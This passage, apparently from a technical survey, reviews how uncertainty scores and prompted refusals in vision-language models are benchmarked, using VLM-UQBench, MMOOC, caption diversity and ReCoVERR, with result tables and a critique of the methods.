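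| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.802 | 0.591 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.611 | 0.768 |
| MoF-Models-7B | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.855 | 0.553 |

Almost 90% of the ignorance score's average advantage on out-of-distribution images comes from DeepSeek, and the two scores are nearly equal for the other models. InternVL's results for invented content are also the reverse of the expected pattern. An operator could reasonably compute both scores, but a high value of either one would not reliably show what caused an error.

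### When the image, the question or both are corrupted

A working uncertainty score should rise when someone blurs the image or makes the question vague. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models, including the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemma 4 12B. Its items were selected from VizWiz questions for which people had already recorded why the answers disagreed. There were 150 clean items, 150 with a poor image, 150 with an unclear question and 122 in which the problem lay in how the image and question fit together, such as a question about "the bottle" when several are visible.

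The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each score separated problematic items from clean ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 for poor images, 0.89 for unclear questions and 0.80 for mismatches with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the values were 0.81, 0.83 and 0.75. Mismatches were the hardest to detect for eight of the nine models.

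VL-Uncertainty, an earlier method that changes both the image and the question, usually did worse than semantic entropy computed from the same kind of samples. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and poor images, VL-Uncertainty scored 0.51 and semantic entropy scored 0.59. So altering the input does not always improve the uncertainty estimate, although this test did not include Visual Semantic Entropy, which changes only the image.

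The benchmark also contains deliberate edits, such as blur, occlusion, typing errors and vague rewrites. For four of the models, Wang and colleagues compared three scores that measure similarity among sampled answers before and after each edit. Sampling alone changes a score slightly, so they counted a score as responding to an edit only if it rose more often than it did between two sets of samples from the same clean question.

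| What changed | Settings with a response above sampling noise | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 117 of 168 | 70% |
| Question | 61 of 120 | 51% |
| Fit between image and question | 16 of 40 | 40% |

The low figure in the last row may be partly due to the edits, because GPT-4o rewrote the questions and nobody checked whether the new versions were ambiguous. In computer-generated scenes, the researchers could guarantee ambiguity by changing a description so that it fitted several objects. For the two models in that test, scores rose much more often after these changes than after a harmless edit.

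A rise in the score only weakly predicts a new error. Wang and colleagues also used generated scenes to find questions that a model answered correctly before an edit and incorrectly after it. The increase in the score separated these cases from the rest with a median AUROC of 0.60. The link between the increase and the new errors was positive and statistically significant in 693 of 1,902 settings (36%), though many settings contained few new errors. The score after the edit did better by itself, with a median AUROC of 0.69. It is also easier to use in practice, because a system that receives a blurred photograph has no clean version for comparison.

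Scores can also become less reliable on corrupted images. When Lau and colleagues added strong noise to VQAv2 images and reran LLaVA-1.5-13B, UMPIRE's AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.804 and semantic entropy's from 0.836 to 0.786.

Answer length explains some of the apparent successes in VLM-UQBench. For Gemma 4 12B, length alone separated poor images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. Gemma refused to answer for 71% of the poor images and 3% of the clean ones, and refusals tend to be longer than answers such as "blue". Controlling for length lowered the best sampling score to 0.67 for Gemma and to 0.51, or chance, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best score remained above 0.8 for InternVL3.5-8B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, which refuse less often. A 20-token limit also cut off most answers from five open models, so their scores describe only the beginnings of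 answers.

Refusals make low entropy harder to interpret. If a model replies in all ten samples that the photograph is too blurred to read, semantic entropy is zero, as it is for ten identical wrong answers.

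## Questions to refuse and shifted questions to answer

A test of abstention needs some questions that a model should refuse in words and some that it should answer, where a refusal counts as a failure. Knowing why a model should refuse a question also helps, because different reasons call for different remedies.

### Three reasons to abstain

Suppose a photograph shows a market stall with a striped awning, a crate of rambutans, and five people, one of them half hidden behind a post. It shows no dog and no price tag. There are three possible reasons for a model not to answer a question about this photograph.

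- The model does not know the answer. The image is enough to tell what fruit is in the crate, but the model may never have learned to recognise rambutans. A better model or a person could answer.
- The image does not contain the answer. Nobody can tell from the photograph how much a customer paid. A better model would not help, although a photograph of the receipt might.
- The question rests on a false premise. "What is the dog eating?" has no right answer because there is no dog, and the most useful reply points this out.

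Unlike a single uncertainty score, a refusal in words can show the user which reason applies. *CSR-Bench* (2026) covers refusals on safety grounds, which are a separate matter.

### Unfamiliar questions and wrong answers

One simple policy is to abstain whenever a question looks unlike the training data, which means that the image $v$ and the question $q$ had a low probability $p(v,q)$ in training. An error detector instead has to estimate the probability that the model's answer is wrong:

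$$P\big(f(v,q) \neq a \mid v,q\big).$$

The market photograph shows how far apart the two can be. The model's answers in this table are invented.

| Question | Familiar kind of question? | Model's answer | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people are there? | yes | 4 | 5 |
| What fruit is in the crate? | yes | lychees | rambutans |
| What is the dog eating? | yes | a bone | there is no dog |
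| Which awning stripes match a fire engine? | no | the red ones | the red ones |
| How much did the customer pay? | no | 5 dollars | the picture does not show it |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar questions would accept the questions about the people, the fruit and the dog, which the model gets wrong, and reject the question about the awning, which the model gets right. It would make the same decision as an error detector only on the question about the price.

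The example is deliberately extreme, because unfamiliar questions are often harder, so familiarity does help somewhat in predicting errors. But when Dancette and colleagues added the output of two such detectors to a selector's inputs, coverage hardly changed.

In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) measured how well six models pick out images that fit none of the given categories. The study later appeared in a journal as *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (2026). One test had 1,800 photographs that fitted one of ten everyday categories, such as cat, ship or truck, and 1,200 that fitted none. Another had 1,000 real electrocardiograms (ECGs), which the models had to sort into normal and abnormal, and 500 images of random lines. In both tests, the prompt allowed the answer "unknown".

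The researchers report precision and recall, from which one can calculate how many valid images each model rejected.

| Model | Photographs outside the categories, rejected | Valid photographs, rejected | Random lines, rejected | Real ECGs, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72% | 0.4% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 76% | 1.9% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 78% | 0.4% | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97% | 1.2% | 97% | 5% |
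| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99% | 1.6% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 2.4% | 100% | 89% |

On photographs, the newer and larger models rejected nearly all the inputs they should have and very few others. On ECGs, GPT-4o-mini rejected almost nine in ten of the real recordings, which Wang and Nalisnick describe as over-rejection.

These precision and recall scores do not depend on whether a model reads the real ECGs correctly. The prompt allowed "unknown" for a recording that the model could not classify, so a model that cannot read ECGs should give that answer for all of them. Qwen 2 7B accepted almost every real ECG. If it was guessing at the diagnoses, its near-perfect detection of unfamiliar images would conceal hundreds of errors, and GPT-4o-mini's more frequent rejections would be safer.

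### Permission to abstain

Older models rarely abstained unless the prompt invited them to. In *Unveiling Uncertainty*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 each question ten times. They labelled a question "known" for a model only if all ten of its answers were right. Then they tested whether the model would refuse the unknown questions and answer the known ones.

Neither model refused any questions with an ordinary prompt. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to say so if it did not know the answer. This table gives the share of questions each model refused after that change. The first two datasets are multiple-choice, and the others need free-text answers.

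| Dataset | 7B model, unknown | 7B model, known | 13B model, unknown | 13B model, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 27% | 7% | 8% | 1% |
| SEED-Bench | 21% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| MobileVQA | 64% | 23% | 75% | 60% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 59% | 48% | 51% | 30% |

Chen and colleagues summarise such results by the share of questions on which the model behaved correctly, either by answering a known question or by refusing an unknown one. For the smaller model on PathVQA, this share rose from 7% to 58%. But only 198 of the 2,808 questions were known to it, so a model that refused everything would have scored 93%. Treated as an uncertainty score with two values, the model's refusals have an AUROC of

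$$0.5 + \frac{0.587 - 0.480}{2} \approx 0.55.$$

The prompt made the model much more cautious, but hardly better at telling what it knew from what it did not.

A second test used questions about events after the models' release. Chen and colleagues collected news articles and pictures from July 2024 and used GPT-3.5 to turn them into 20,968 multiple-choice questions. With the ordinary prompt, the LLaVA models again refused none. When allowed to abstain, the larger model refused 24% and the smaller one refused 57%, according to the counts. The paper prints 42.82% for the smaller model, but that is the share it answered.

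Two closed models did better on a sample of 1,000 news questions. With the added sentence, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 6.1% to 69.7%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 13.3% to 67.7%. The researchers assumed that no model could know any of the answers, which may be too strict because a picture or the wording of the options can sometimes give an answer away. The test also included no questions the models were expected to be able to answer, so it cannot measure how many good answers the same prompt would suppress.

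In results that are now historical, Wang and Nalisnick took 1,000 photographs from everyday categories and damaged them with increasing amounts of noise, blur, pixelation or blended-in patterns. Accuracy fell as the damage increased. When the prompt allowed "unknown" for very ambiguous images, the models rejected more of the badly damaged ones, and in several settings nearly all of their remaining answers were correct.

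The larger models needed less prompting to abstain. Shown a very noisy picture of a cat, Llama 3.2 answered "dog", while Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini replied that none of the categories fitted, even without permission to abstain. Some older models abstained far more often when they described the image first. Qwen 2 7B rejected 22% of photographs outside the ten categories when it had to answer immediately, but 92% when it wrote a caption before answering. Writing a caption first made almost no difference to Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini.

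The near-perfect results come from an easy task. A model choosing among ten everyday categories has far fewer ways to be confidently wrong than one answering an open question about a partly hidden detail.

### Galaxies and caption diversity

Letting the models abstain did not work on 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape. The volunteers' votes show how ambiguous each image is. Wang and Nalisnick asked the models to choose one of four shapes, or "unknown" if an image was very ambiguous.

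Accuracy fell sharply on the images the volunteers disagreed on, and letting the models abstain improved it only slightly. Sampling several answers did not help, since the models' average confidence stayed about the same however much the volunteers disagreed. The researchers suspect that the models lack the specialist knowledge needed to identify a galaxy as ambiguous. A model must have learned what faint spiral arms look like to detect that an image might or might not show them.

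An operator would like to know in advance whether abstention will work on a new kind of image. For this, Wang and Nalisnick propose caption diversity. The model writes $n$ captions for one image with some randomness, and a separate text model turns each caption into an embedding $z_i$. The score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of captions:

$$d = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(z_i, z_j).$$

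Three captions with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a diversity of 0.2. The researchers used 20 captions per image. On the damaged photographs, diversity rose with the amount of damage. The images that a model rejected also had more diverse captions than the images it classified. On the galaxy images, diversity stayed about the same as the volunteers' disagreement grew.

The test requires no correct answers, only some images known to be more ambiguous than others, which an operator could make by blurring clear images in steps. If the captions do not become more varied as the blur increases, the model's refusals probably cannot be trusted on that kind of material. More varied captions are weaker evidence that the refusals can be trusted, because a model might respond to blur and still miss the ambiguities that matter to a specialist. The support for the method also comes from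 only one kind of image where abstention worked and one where it failed.

Caption diversity, like EigenScore, misses errors that appear in every sample, so a model that describes an ambiguous galaxy the same way 20 times looks certain.

### Testing refusals and answers together

A model that always refuses gets full marks on a benchmark with only unanswerable questions. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) combines such questions with others that look doubtful but have an answer. It has more than 41,000 image-question pairs in yes/no, multiple-choice and free-text form. They cover eight kinds of shift, and a model should refuse the questions in five of them. Four of those five kinds come from *MoHoBench*, an earlier set of over 12,000 unanswerable questions.

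| Kind | Example | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | reading a sign that is too blurred | refuse |
| False premise | the colour of a man's hat when he wears none | refuse |
| Uncertain space or physics | which cup is behind a plate when the depth is unclear | refuse |
| Unclear symbols or logic | the next figure in a pattern with too few examples | refuse |
| Missing background | the meaning of a gesture from an unknown culture | refuse |
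| Misleading premise | what is at the centre of "this Picasso painting", which is a photograph | answer |
| Partly answerable | what a person is doing and what the weather is like, with no weather visible | answer the first part |
| Mismatched context | what is on the table at a "formal dinner" that is really a beach scene | answer |

A model should therefore refuse some questions with false premises and answer others. If the question is about something that isn't there, such as a missing hat, there is nothing to answer. If the false premise is incidental, the model should ignore or correct it and answer the rest. All five kinds of question to refuse in MMOOC involve missing evidence or false premises, so it provides little evidence of whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge.

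Zhu and colleagues tested 18 models. Three newer models judged the responses, and their judgments about refusals matched human judgments in 96.78% of a sample of 2,000 responses. The table averages the published results for ten of the models, giving each kind of question and each format equal weight. The last column shows how often each model refused when given a question without the image.

| Model | Refused, of questions to refuse | Accuracy on questions to answer | Refused without the image |
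|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 56% | 80% | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35% | 80% | 30% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 32% | 76% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 31% | 81% | 20% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3% | 39% | 10% |
| o1 (closed) | 48% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 40% | 74% | 26% |
| o3 (closed) | 31% | 73% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 19% | 51% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 19% | 57% | 4% |

Even the best model answered 44% of the questions it should have refused. But refusing more does not have to mean answering less accurately, because Gemma-4-26B refused the most and was also among the most accurate on the questions it should have answered. Larger or newer models were not consistently better. LLaVA-1.5 almost never refused, as in the 2024 study.

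The poor scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro need checking before anyone treats them as typical. Refusing too often or too rarely should hurt a model on either the questions to answer or the questions to refuse, but these two models did badly on both. On free-text questions with a mismatched context, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 58%, a gap that is hard to explain by ability. The judges also counted 30% of Gemini's free-text responses to questions with missing background as refusals, but gave its explanations an average mark of only 10.5%. Empty or cut-off responses could produce these results.

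These are the newest closed models in the comparison. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 only as judges, so MMOOC does not show how often those two models refuse.

The individual results also rest on fewer questions than the size of the benchmark suggests. Nearly all refusal rates are multiples of 2%, so there were probably about 50 questions for each combination of question kind and format. With so few, a single rate could be off by more than ten percentage points by chance.

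Gemma-4-26B refused 88% of free-text questions with a false premise, but only 20% when the question offered four options. When the uncertainty was about space or physics, it refused 34% in free text and 86% in multiple choice. Qwen3-VL-8B shows the same reversal. The multiple-choice rate on false premises may be low because every option can imply that the premise is true. For example, if the options for the color of a man's hat are red, blue, green and black, each one implies that he has a hat. An operator who measures refusals in one format therefore cannot assume that the result holds in another.

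### Recognising an unanswerable question and refusing it

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also helped to build MMOOC. Zhu and colleagues kept a generated question only if all three models agreed on whether it could be answered from the image and general knowledge, and people then checked the result. So o3 must have judged most of the retained questions correctly when asked directly whether they were answerable. But when it was given the questions it should have refused, without being asked to judge them, it refused only 31%.

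This gap suggests that in many cases where models fail to refuse, they still recognise the problem. That would explain why one added sentence can change a model's behaviour so much. The evidence is indirect, because the selection removed questions on which the three models disagreed, and people corrected some of the labels.

The results without images are hard to interpret because a model should refuse any question about a missing picture. Gemma-4-26B's 92% refusal rate may simply be the right behaviour, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of the questions without a picture. Zhu and colleagues suggest that high refusal rates in this test may mean that the wording of some questions reveals that they are unanswerable, or that the models are generally cautious. Removing the images from answerable questions as well would show how much the wording reveals.

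Zhu and colleagues also attached questions from existing datasets to the wrong images, which raises a similar difficulty. Qwen3-VL-30B refused 83% of the free-text questions but only 4% of the yes/no ones. Some of the low refusal rates on yes/no questions may be legitimate, because a question such as "Is there a dog in the picture?" still has an answer when the picture changes.

### What post-training changed

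Zhu and colleagues further trained three small models using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to prefer the better of two responses. The table shows the effect of supervised fine-tuning. The refusal score measures how well a response identifies the missing information and explains why it does not answer. MMStar is a general test of image understanding.

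| Model | Refusal score | Accuracy on questions to answer | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 14.5 → 27.0 | 76.0 → 90.0 | 64.2 → 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.0 → 49.5 | 82.0 → 84.0 | 65.1 → 61.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 27.5 → 41.0 | 82.0 → 80.0 | 60.8 → 56.4 |

Refusals improved in all three models without a consistent loss on MMOOC's answerable questions, but each model lost about four or five points on MMStar. Those losses could come from unnecessary refusals or from weaker image understanding; which one cannot be determined from the scores. DPO had smaller effects, raising the refusal score by 1.5 to 6 points and lowering the MMStar score by about two.

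Changing only the prompt led to a similar trade-off. An instruction to refuse made Qwen3-VL-8B better on the questions it should refuse and worse on those it should answer. Asking it to reason step by step gave a better balance between the two.

### Looking for more evidence before abstaining

A strict threshold can also make a system abstain far too often. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, give an example with BLIP-2 on A-OKVQA. With a threshold meant to keep risk below 10%, the system answered under 4% of the questions and withheld about 94% of its correct answers. Their method, ReCoVERR, looks for more evidence in the image before it gives up:

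1. The multimodal model answers the question. If its confidence passes the threshold, the system gives that answer as usual.
2. Otherwise, the system turns the question and the answer into a statement, such as "the floor tiles have two colours".
3. A language model writes follow-up questions, such as which colours the tiles have, and the multimodal model answers them.
4. The system keeps only follow-up answers that are both reliable and relevant.
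5. If the collected evidence supports the statement with a probability of at least 0.9, the system gives its original answer. If not, it asks more questions, and abstains after ten rounds of ten.

For a risk tolerance $r$, a follow-up answer counts as reliable if the model's confidence in it is at least $1-r$. To test relevance, a language model estimates the probability of the statement $H$ given the evidence $S$, and again given its negation $\bar S$. The evidence is relevant if

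$$\big|P(H \mid S) - P(H \mid \bar S)\big| \ge 0.2.$$

In one example, BLIP-2 answers with low confidence that a bus has the colours of the British flag. When asked for the bus's colours, it answers yellow and blue with high confidence. This contradicts the first answer, so the system abstains.

The next table gives coverage and risk on A-OKVQA with the threshold alone and with ReCoVERR. The confidences of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP are recalibrated.

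| Model | Risk tolerance | Coverage, threshold | Coverage, ReCoVERR | Risk, threshold | Risk, ReCoVERR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 10% | 3.4% | 23.6% | 4.1% | 14.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 26.4% | 38.7% | 8.5% | 11.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 25.1% | 45.4% | 8.2% | 11.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 20% | 21.9% | 36.7% | 11.9% | 16.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 20% | 56.6% | 65.0% | 17.5% | 18.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 59.3% | 72.7% | 16.5% | 19.5% |

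Coverage rose by 8 to 20 points. Srinivasan and colleagues write that accuracy did not decrease, but risk rose in all six cases and exceeded the 10% tolerance for every model. At the 20% tolerance, risk stayed within the limit, partly because it had been below the limit under the plain threshold. For LLaVA-1.5, about a third of the additional answers were wrong.

Part of ReCoVERR's extra coverage comes from accepting more risk. With ReCoVERR at the 10% tolerance, BLIP-2 answered 23.6% of the questions at 14.0% risk. With the plain threshold for the 20% tolerance, it answered nearly as many, 21.9%, at a lower risk of 11.9% and without follow-up questions. The gain for LLaVA-1.5 looks more genuine, since its coverage rose by 20 points while its risk rose by three.

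Srinivasan and colleagues took the system calibrated on A-OKVQA and applied it unchanged to OK-VQA and to Sherlock, a task that requires plausible inferences from clues in an image. This was the closest they came to a test under shift, and they did not test adversarial questions. Recall here is the share of the model's correct answers that the system gives.

| Task and model | Risk tolerance | Risk, threshold | Risk, ReCoVERR | Recall, threshold | Recall, ReCoVERR |
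|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, BLIP-2 | 20% | 15.4% | 25.7% | 25.4% | 45.0% |
| OK-VQA, InstructBLIP | 20% | 18.5% | 22.8% | 56.3% | 70.8% |
| Sherlock, BLIP-2 | 10% | 11.1% | 15.7% | 24.9% | 25.8% |
| Sherlock, InstructBLIP | 10% | 9.7% | 10.9% | 33.4% | 35.5% |

ReCoVERR exceeded the tolerance in all four cases, while the plain threshold did so in one. On Sherlock, the extra risk yielded almost no additional correct answers. OK-VQA is also a mild shift because, like A-OKVQA, it requires outside knowledge.

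Adversarial questions would probably cause ReCoVERR more trouble, because its evidence comes from the same model that gave the doubtful answer. Lowering the confidence required of follow-up answers from 0.8 to 0.5 raised BLIP-2's risk from 16.1% to 28.4%. Overconfidence on shifted questions would have a similar effect, and systematic errors may recur in every follow-up answer. ReCoVERR can only turn abstentions into answers, so it never rechecks a wrong answer that passes the first threshold.
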